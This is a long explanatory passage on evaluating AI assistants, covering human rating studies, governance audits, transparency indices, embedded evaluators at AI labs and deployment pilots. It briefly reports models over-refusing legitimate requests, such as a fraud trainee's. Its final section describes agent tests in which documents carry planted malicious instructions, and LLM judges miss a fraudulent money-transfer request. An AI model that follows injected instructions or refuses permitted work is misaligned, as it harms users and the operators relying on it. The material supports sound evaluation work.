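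The credit union could start with the five rules where a mistake would do the most harm. Testing them would take 60 cases, six hours of labelling and about $70 for three trials with the cheaper model. When a rule changed, staff would need to review only its 12 cases and any that combined it with other rules.

Testing an agent that moves money costs more, because it requires a realistic copy of the firm's database and tools. For each banking task in τ-Knowledge, two reviewers who had not written it checked the answer and worked through at least one solution by hand. Few small firms could do that alone. A supplier that sells the same assistant to many credit unions could build the test database once and provide test cases with blanks for each firm's limits. Each credit union would still have to fill in the blanks and approve the labels, and it should keep a few cases that the supplier has never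 seen.

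## Studies of how people judge ethically disputed answers

The bank's rules let a customer who is behind on two loans raise her overdraft limit, but they don't specify whether the assistant should mention her debts when she asks how to do it. Researchers study questions like this by asking many people to judge the same answers. The studies show which judgements people share, which depend on context and which differ between groups, though LaCroix and Luccioni argued that a popular answer may still be wrong.

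### The same request in two contexts

Most safety tests present a request without saying who sent it or why. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) added that information to harmful-looking requests from an existing test of refusals. They based their contexts on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns and on what terms it is shared. For example, a question about how fraudsters open accounts in other people's names might come from a trainee on a bank's fraud team or from a member of a forum that trades stolen passports.

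According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark pairs each of 450 requests with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Sun, Zhan and colleagues used a power analysis to calculate how many raters they needed to detect a difference of a given size. Smaller panels are unreliable when opinion is divided. If 60% of people would call an answer unsafe, the chance that most of a random panel would call it safe is 35% with three people and 17% with 21.

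Context had a statistically significant effect on people's verdicts (p < 0.0001), but the p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. The researchers designed each pair of contexts to produce different verdicts. The result is therefore good evidence that people take context into account, but not that context would change the verdict on most ordinary messages.

Seven models from around 2024 judged the same combinations. Their agreement with the human majority ranged from 78% for GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Commercial models differed from people particularly in the safe contexts, so they might well refuse the fraud trainee when most people would think a refusal unnecessary.

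Knowing a user's circumstances can also make an ordinary answer look worse. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, collected advice on money and health from three models. When an LLM judge was given the circumstances of highly vulnerable users, its safety score for identical advice fell from 5 out of 7 to 3. Human evaluators might have reacted differently. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), another version of the study, reports that mentioning the circumstances in the user's message improved the advice slightly but did not close the gap. A tester who sees only a question about an overdraft could therefore pass a reply that they would fail if they knew the user had missed payments.

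### Safety ratings from different groups

People agree much more about what a model did than about whether it should have done it. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), the source of CASE-Bench's requests, six annotators labelled the same 100 replies as refusals or compliance, and their average agreement was about 90%.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked the more contentious question of whether a reply was unsafe. They recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. For each conversation, raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Among the remaining 104 raters, about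 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The experts were usually stricter. They considered 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority considered them safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The raters may have overlooked real dangers, or the experts, who also write the company's rating guidelines, may have applied a standard that most people don't share.

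Disagreement also varied between groups. White raters agreed with one another most when measured by the share who chose the most popular verdict, but Latino raters agreed most on a measure of inter-rater reliability. The two rankings can differ because reliability measures usually correct for chance agreement, as kappa does. Aroyo and colleagues also cite Goyal and colleagues, who found that African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments significantly differently from other raters. The choice of raters can therefore affect the ground truth.

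Some of the disagreement is still noise. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere beliefs from mistakes and badly designed questions. *SimBench* (2025) reprints a question about one conversation from a companion set of 990, which people in the US and India rated. In that conversation, the chatbot ends by telling the user that they don't have to talk to it. A rater who marked this unsafe might have seen it as emotional manipulation or clicked the wrong button.

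Repeated ratings help to distinguish real objections from random errors. If each rater wrongly objects to 20% of replies at random, the chance that a particular rater wrongly objects to all of five similar replies is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If many raters object to all five, and they have something in common, their objections are probably real.

### What a majority vote hides

Suppose the bank asks 100 customers, 20 of whom have missed a loan payment, to judge three replies to the woman who wants a larger overdraft. The numbers of objections are invented.

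| Reply | Objections from 80 who never missed a payment | Objections from 20 who have | All objections | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the steps | 8 | 2 | 10% | Acceptable |
| Gives the steps and asks whether her brother could borrow elsewhere | 20 | 5 | 25% | Acceptable |
| Lists her missed payments, then gives the steps | 8 | 17 | 25% | Acceptable |

A benchmark that stored only the majority verdicts would treat the three replies as equally good. Adding the overall share of objections would show that the first reply is less controversial than the other two. Only a breakdown by group distinguishes the second reply, which a quarter of each group objects to, from the third, which 85% of the people most likely to receive it object to. That group has only 20 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the 85% figure is wide, from about 64% to 95%, but it is still far above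 the 10% in the other group.

Small panels make the problem worse. Aroyo and colleagues note that most labelling tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. If the bank picked three of its 100 customers at random, there would be a 51% chance that none had ever missed a payment.

The published CASE-Bench data include every vote and the share of people who chose "safe", according to BriansIDP's repository for the project. These data would distinguish the first reply from the others but not the second from the third, because the listed fields contain nothing about the voters. Designers who want to publish details about voters can use the format in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), which has a field for raters' demographics.

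### Preferences across countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person completed a survey about how a language model should behave and was then asked to hold six conversations with models: two on any topic, two about the person's values and two about something controversial in their community. People rated up to four models' replies to their opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no guidelines on what made a reply good.

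Most people in the survey rated factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness as important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at only 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. People therefore disagreed about whether a model should share their values, as well as about which values those were. This supports the view that quality is easier to standardise than ethics, at least when people rate broad principles.

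Those principles were only weakly related to the qualities people rated highly in actual conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Whatever the cause, a bank should show its customers real replies instead of just asking them what they value.

The dataset is better evidence of differences between people than between countries. Britain and the US supplied 300 people each, leaving about 900 from all other countries, or roughly a dozen per country. With a standard deviation of 26, an average from 12 people has a margin of error of about 15 points. All the participants spoke English, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated. Participants also chose their own topics, so ratings from one country might be lower because its participants asked harder questions.

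### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

Older tests of machine ethics, such as ETHICS, mark a model's moral judgement as right or wrong. *MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning behind a judgement. It contains 1,000 dilemmas in which a model either advises someone or has to act itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote its 23,018 scoring criteria, at least 20 per dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each dilemma's criteria. The criteria have weights from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point.

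In simplified form, the score is the weight of the criteria a response satisfies divided by the total weight, ignoring minus signs. A response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. The table applies this to two replies about the overdraft, using a short list of invented criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply that favours raising the limit | Reply that advises against it |
|---|---|---|---|
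| Notes that she is behind on two loans | +3 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Recognises that the decision is hers | +2 | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Explains what happens if her brother doesn't repay her | +2 | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| Suggests hiding her debts from another lender | −3 | Satisfied (avoided) | Satisfied (avoided) |

Both replies score 8 out of 10, although they give opposite advice. One of them would fail a test that accepted only one verdict as correct.

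To check that the criteria did not favour one conclusion, the researchers had experts write good arguments for both sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the researchers had assigned the conclusions in the first set at random, so the averages would have come out roughly equal even if each list of criteria favoured one side. Measuring the gap between the two arguments within each dilemma would have been a better test.

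On average, the reasoning of 14 models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for weighing considerations logically. The scoring method may partly explain the high figure, because a model gets credit for every harmful suggestion it leaves out, even if it writes very little. In a separate set of 150 cases, the models were told which ethical theory to apply. They averaged about 65% for Kantianism and utilitarianism, but 57% to 58% for virtue ethics and for Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people.

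*MoReBench* scores correlated at between −0.25 and 0.22 with tests of user preference, general reasoning, mathematics and coding. Ren and colleagues found that ETHICS scores, by contrast, closely follow general capability. *MoReBench* may therefore measure something those tests don't, but with only 14 models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true correlation of 0.6. Length also affects the ranking, since a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. In the five model families compared, the largest model never came first within its family, but it did in four of them after a correction for length.

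With this method, people disagree about the criteria for a good reply instead of the verdict, and that disagreement may be easier to manage. People who disagree about the overdraft can still agree that a good reply should consider what happens if the brother doesn't repay. But 83% of the experts were from the US, Britain or Canada, and a panel from elsewhere might have given more weight to a sister's duty to help her brother.

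### Unstable measures of cultural values

Researchers often measure "cultural alignment", or how closely a model reflects a culture's common beliefs, by giving the model an opinion survey and comparing its answers with people's. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether this method produces stable results. They gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, for example by listing the answers from "not at all important" to "very important" rather than the reverse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, so a change in format alone could make a model seem to reflect a different culture.

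Asking the models to answer as people from a particular country did not solve the problem. Even with prompts optimised by a program, the average distance between models' and people's answers was 1.94 times the average distance between countries. Part of that gap may come from comparing a model's individual answers with national averages, which tend to be less extreme.

Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When the model had to choose between saving people in two countries, it favoured some countries over others. When it could also answer "no preference", it did so for every pair of the 11 countries tested. They argue that the apparent bias was largely a product of the forced choice. But the forced-choice result may still matter if an assistant has to decide which of two customers to help first, so a test should offer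 the same options the assistant will have in use.

Stable answers could mislead too. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models portrayed different countries similarly, placing them near the middle of almost every scale. A model that gave the same moderate answers for every country would look well aligned with a country whose people held moderate views.

Tests of safety judgements can have a similar problem. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DSTC 12, a competition in which teams built programs to detect unsafe replies. The score was the chance that a program rated a random unsafe reply as riskier than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. On conversations in several languages, the best team scored 0.96. On replies that might break local customs or laws, both teams scored 0.48 and the organisers'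 own baseline scored 0.51.

The high score shows that a program can recognise the same kinds of harm in translation, but not that it can identify what people in each country consider harmful. The low scores are harder to interpret. With 437 cultural test cases, sampling error is about 0.05 either way, so all three results are indistinguishable from guessing. Only two teams took part, both using small models. GPT-4o supplied the cultural labels, and a single graduate student checked them. The organisers defined "unsafe" by a general list of hazards, such as violent crime and hate, whereas the cultural labels depended on local norms. The programs may have failed partly because they were applying the general definition.

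### A shared minimum, results by group or local norms

When people disagree, an evaluator still has to decide how to use their verdicts. One option is to set a minimum standard that applies everywhere, as CASE-Bench does by labelling crimes involving children unsafe in every context. A shared minimum makes systems comparable and protects people whom a local majority might ignore. However, a list short enough for almost everyone to accept would not cover the overdraft, and extending it would impose its writers' views on everyone else. The gap between Aroyo and colleagues' experts and the raters suggests that this could happen even within one country.

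Evaluators could instead report results by group, which would keep the disagreement visible. The bank would then learn that 85% of customers with missed payments objected to the third reply. But the assistant can send only one reply, and a table of objections doesn't establish whose view should prevail. Sometimes the bank can avoid the choice by having the assistant ask whether the customer would like information about debt advice. The groups are also crude. Dividing Aroyo and colleagues' 104 raters among the 12 combinations of age and ethnic group in the original plan would leave an average of fewer than nine in each, and two people in the same combination may have little in common.

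Locally set norms produce a decision, and they suit cases where customs differ, such as questions about alcohol, which Alloula and colleagues say are acceptable in some countries and unsafe in many Arabic-speaking ones. But a local majority may want something unjust. Suppose the bank opens in a country where most customers think a married woman needs her husband's permission to borrow. An assistant that asked for his permission would follow the local norm but discriminate against married women.

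This last objection is a good reason for the shared minimum to ban discrimination, even where most customers would vote against the ban. The overdraft reply is better suited to a local norm, because a tactless reminder does less harm and customers can reasonably want different things. If the bank surveys its customers to choose the wording, it should recruit extra people who have missed payments and publish their answers separately. Otherwise, the 80 customers who will probably never receive the message could outvote the 20 who might.

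## Audits and document reviews of governance

A governance auditor checks who at the bank decided how its assistant mentions a customer's debts, whether they had the authority to do so, and what the bank did when customers complained.

An auditor can't establish how an assistant is governed by sending it messages. If the auditor asks "Who approved your refund rule?", the model may produce a plausible name even if nobody approved the rule. Two banks could also run identical assistants, although one reviews every change to the instructions and the other lets any engineer edit them. The assistants would score the same on any set of prompts until an engineer at the second bank made a mistake.

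The auditor needs evidence from the organisation itself (the examples are invented):

| Evidence | Example from the bank | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A log of changes to the assistant's instructions | Changes that nobody approved |
| Access rights | A list of accounts that can edit the instructions | A former contractor's account that still works |
| Named owners | The manager responsible for the refund rule | A rule whose owner left in March |
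| Incident procedures | Steps for switching the assistant off, with notes from the last drill | An emergency number that nobody answers at night |
| Decisions taken | Minutes of meetings about whether to launch | Poor test results that never delayed anything |

Test prompts can still reveal signs of a governance problem. If the assistant issues a refund without an identity check, the bank has broken its own rule, but an auditor can learn only from the records whether anyone noticed.

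### A control on paper and in use

A control is a measure that prevents or detects mistakes. For example, a company might require its head of customer service to approve every change to the assistant's instructions before it goes live. An auditor can confirm in an hour that this control exists by reading the policy and looking at the approval form. Finding out whether it works takes longer because the auditor has to trace individual changes.

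She should start from the software's log of changes. If she started from the folder of approval forms, every change she looked at would have a form. Suppose the log lists 40 changes in a year:

| What the records show | Number of changes |
|---|---|
| Approved before going live | 31 |
| Approved afterwards | 6 |
| No approval on file | 3 |

The control worked in at most 31 of 40 cases, or 78%. The true figure could be lower if the manager signed some changes without reading them. An auditor would have reason to suspect this if the manager approved a four-page change within 20 seconds, or had never sent one back. The auditor could also try to publish an unapproved change in a copy of the system, to see whether the software blocks it.

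An audit sample with no failures can still miss a substantial failure rate. If a bank makes hundreds of changes and a share *f* of them lack approval, the chance that 25 randomly chosen changes were all approved is about (1 − *f*)^25. This is 5% when *f* is about 11%, so 25 clean results rule out only failure rates above about 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. Sixty clean results would lower that limit to about 5%.

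The result also goes out of date when staff or software change. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue for replacing occasional technical tests with ongoing evaluation based on existing public law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement. A private bank could get a similar effect by writing repeated checks into its contract with the model's developer.

### Scores for what companies disclose

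Outsiders usually can't see a developer's internal records, so they score what it publishes. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each describing information that a company could disclose. The index has three parts:

- **Upstream (34 indicators):** training data, the people who produce it, computing power and environmental costs.
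- **Model (30):** capabilities, risks, safeguards and how the company releases new versions.
- **Downstream (36):** who uses the model, what the company forbids, how it monitors problems and who is accountable.

Several indicators concern governance directly, covering whether a company discloses serious security incidents, has a body that reviews important issues before deployment, and publishes a policy protecting whistleblowers. Others, such as a change log and a protocol for retiring old versions, are useful to a bank that rents a model.

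Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit reports on their practices. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves. AI agents helped with the search, and people reviewed everything the agents found. IBM scored highest, with 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

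The fall in the average score overstates how much less companies disclosed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index, and all scored below average. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Several companies in both editions also lost points, from two for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral, but the researchers had changed the indicators between editions, so a company could lose points without publishing any less. AI21 Labs is a clearer case of reduced disclosure, because it disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

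Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and much of the rise in scores between 2023 and 2024 came from information that companies published after the researchers began asking for reports.

More fundamentally, the index measures what companies disclose. A company can earn the point for whistleblower protection with a policy that its employees don't trust, and a company with excellent controls would lose points if it kept them private.

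The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, tries to judge companies' actual practices. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. The experts relied on public material and companies' answers to a survey, so a low grade can reflect poor practice, poor disclosure or both. Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* in July 2025 that an earlier edition had not taken all of its safety work into account. The grades also depend on the panel's views about which risks matter most, so a bank could learn more from the evidence behind a grade than from the grade itself.

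### Legal duties as benchmarks

Evaluators can test compliance with some legal duties by prompting a model, but need records to check others. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translated the EU's AI Act into technical requirements, matched these with existing benchmarks and ran the resulting suite on 12 models. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), the suite had about 27 benchmarks and none of the models fully met the Act's requirements.

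This finding is limited because the Act does not name these benchmarks or set pass marks for them, so a poor score is a warning without legal force. *COMPL-AI Framework* also found serious shortcomings in the benchmarks and noted that developers might demonstrate better compliance by giving regulators private information.

The suite covers some duties well. For robustness, it includes the BoolQ Contrast Set, in which small edits to reading passages or yes-or-no questions change the right answer, and LLM RuLES, which tests whether a model follows simple rules. However, the published list of benchmarks includes no technical ones for human agency.

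The table applies the same division to the bank. Its last two columns are illustrations and do not come from the suite.

| Duty | What prompts can test | What needs records or interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Whether small changes of wording cause mistakes | Whether staff fix the mistakes they find |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Whether the assistant admits it when asked | Whether every version of the app displays the notice |
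| Human oversight | Whether the assistant transfers a customer who asks for a person | Whether that person can overrule the assistant, and ever has |
| Keeping logs | Almost nothing | Whether the logs are complete and how long the bank keeps them |
| Managing risk | Whether particular known risks occur | Who accepted the remaining risks, and on what evidence |

A benchmark for human oversight could therefore test whether a system transfers the customer to an employee but miss the more important question of whether that employee can oversee the decision. An employee with 30 seconds per case and no power to reverse a refusal provides no oversight.

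### What certificates and official standards establish

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, including policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting failures. Independent certifiers can examine the system and issue a certificate. They normally look for evidence that staff follow the system.

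The certificate does not establish that any model is safe or accurate. Its scope might also cover a supplier's software development but leave out the assistant the bank wants to buy, so the bank should read the scope statement before relying on the certificate.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is voluntary guidance organised into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify organisations against it, so a supplier that calls itself "aligned with NIST" may have done thorough work or only quickly completed a checklist.

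In January 2026, NIST published draft voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models, covering how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. These practices could make scores easier to compare, but each organisation still has to decide what counts as a correct answer under its own policy.

In Europe, technical standards can carry more legal weight. Once the European Commission has formally recognised a "harmonised" standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the AI Act. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the main set of these standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is not an automatic substitute, because it covers how an organisation manages AI, while the Act also regulates the product.

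Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. They add that these evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information.

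China is building a shared, state-led benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026. The benchmark will evaluate models on six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Its designers also list 31 risks, in five categories, that it must cover. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight. A common national test could make models easier to compare, but these dimensions mostly concern how a model behaves, so a regulator would still need records to find out whether a company had acted on a bad result.

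### Assessors inside AI companies

An auditor who works inside a company can see more of its records. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses risks that arise earlier, when a company uses a model internally, as well as faults in procedures, such as a monitoring system that does not cover every deployment.

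In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like" access. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can, however, require them to remove some sensitive information.

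OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors, each with a particular task: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

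Two of the assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their terms in some detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. The table compares these terms with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
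| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

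Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This rule protects the company from rumours, but it could keep an employee's account from being published if no document supports it.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and had to approve its staff. The unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

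Critics made the same point about the programme as a whole. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

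An audit of governance can miss internal disagreement if its assessors can't read staff messages. A formal record may show that a manager approved a release, while the messages show that three engineers asked for a delay. But a company has legitimate reasons to limit access, since private messages contain personal information and details of unrelated work. A narrow audit could manage without full access to messages if its assessors could choose which decisions to examine and request everything relevant to them.

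### Redactions and unfavourable findings

METR's work at Anthropic is an early test of these arrangements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal document from August. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers move faster.

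The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence, because an assessor with deep access will find more secrets to remove than one who sees only a report written for outsiders. It is more useful to know whether the assessor can disclose that redactions occurred and how they affected the conclusions. METR could disclose both, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence.

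In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The publication of this disagreement is better evidence of independence than a contract that permits disagreement, although one case can't show what would happen if an assessor found something much more damaging.

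Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since publishing that would not help an attacker. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* similarly distinguishes specific, fixable security vulnerabilities, which Transluce reports to developers in advance, from broader flaws in a model's behaviour.

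Money could also affect independence. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it may profit when customers trust the models it evaluates.

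### Why access alone is not evidence

A Brookings article from September 2026 is titled *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. An assessor with full access could still spend six weeks reading the wrong files. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites a similar view from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

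Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts because the company makes standard claims and auditors share methods for testing them. AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra also worries that standards can't develop if everyone depends on opaque judgements.

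This criticism is strongest for predictions about future models, where even perfect records would leave much uncertain. It is weaker for ordinary governance, where an auditor can use one dated log entry to refute a claim that the right person approved a change before it went live.

Evaluators have also begun to write standards for their own work. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Such a standard can help readers judge whether an assessor was free to investigate, but the assessor still needs specific criteria to check.

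The bank's internal auditor already has an employee's access, so her main task is to turn promises into claims she can test. "We take changes to the assistant seriously" is too vague to test, but she can test "No change went live last year without prior approval" because it specifies an action, a period and a standard. The log shows nine late or missing approvals, so that claim is false. She should then find out what the bank did about those nine changes, because a committee that received her report and changed nothing would be another control that didn't work in practice.

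## Pilots, incidents and practice in working deployments

A bank's assistant can give customers wrong answers even if the bank approves and logs every change to it. Evaluators can learn how finished applications perform by testing them directly, studying incidents, or asking companies how they check their own systems.

### Seventeen applications in Singapore

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched organisations with outside testers, began in February 2025. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), all 17 applications had to be live or intended for launch. Twelve served employees and five served the public. These five pairings show the range:

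| Organisation and application | Tester | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport: chatbot for travellers | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Unsafe content, invented answers and over-refusal |
| Changi General Hospital: summaries of medical reports | Softserve | Extracted facts and recommendations for follow-up |
| Standard Chartered: draft emails to wealth management clients | PwC | Unsupported or contradictory statements |
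| MIND Interview: screening of job candidates | Fairly | Differences in outcome by sex and race |
| Fourtitude: customer service for Malaysian public bodies and utilities | AIDX | Offence to religious, cultural and racial sensitivities |

Ready-made benchmarks were useful for general risks such as toxic content, but they could not check answers drawn from a company's internal documents. Standard metrics, such as a general score for summaries, might also give every fact in a colonoscopy report equal weight, although a wrong number of polyps could make the whole summary useless. Softserve therefore checked the extracted facts separately. It also ran them through the decision tree in the medical guidelines, which helped show whether a bad recommendation came from misreading the report or from a later step.

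Thirteen of the 17 pairings struggled to find suitable test data, and most testers ended up with a few hundred cases. With 300 cases, a clean result would rule out only failure rates above about 1%. In an article included with the pilot's findings, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts would catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent prompts is actually 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. The larger number strengthens Mohiuddin's case for simulating situations where failure is likely instead of testing at random, although such tests can't measure how often ordinary users will see a failure.

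The organisers chose not to ask for the test results, so the pilot provides good evidence about the difficulties of testing but none about how many applications passed. Singapore has continued the pairings since July 2025 as the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

### One model, three institutes and different scores

Even a ready-made benchmark can give different results at different sites. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same public tests on one open model, Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these scores:

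| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K), correct answers | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), F1 score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the arithmetic test, the institutes had used different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different code for finding the final answer in its text. A model can lose marks if it reaches the limit before giving its answer. The institutes found the differences by sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, and Singapore's score then rose by more than six points.

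The reading comprehension scores differed because the teams chose to prompt the model differently. The American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with skilled prompting, and the others are closer to what a casual user would get. A bank should test with the instructions its own assistant will use.

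### Tests across languages and with agents

The institutes' second exercise covered ten languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that two open models were usually slightly less safe in other languages than in English. In several languages, including Malay and Cantonese, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions, so neither "refused" nor "complied" would describe the reply well. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

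A third exercise, first published in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two agents attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. On average, one agent passed 46% of the tasks and the other 23%. Depending on the language, the better of two LLM judges disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of cases, and the other on 23% to 41%. When they disagreed, the judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both judges classified the request as harmless.

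The agents may have passed some tests only because they were incompetent. On tasks where the user was innocent but a document contained malicious instructions, they did better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were worse at following the planted instructions in Farsi, since their tool calls failed much more often in that language. If so, improving their Farsi could make them less safe.

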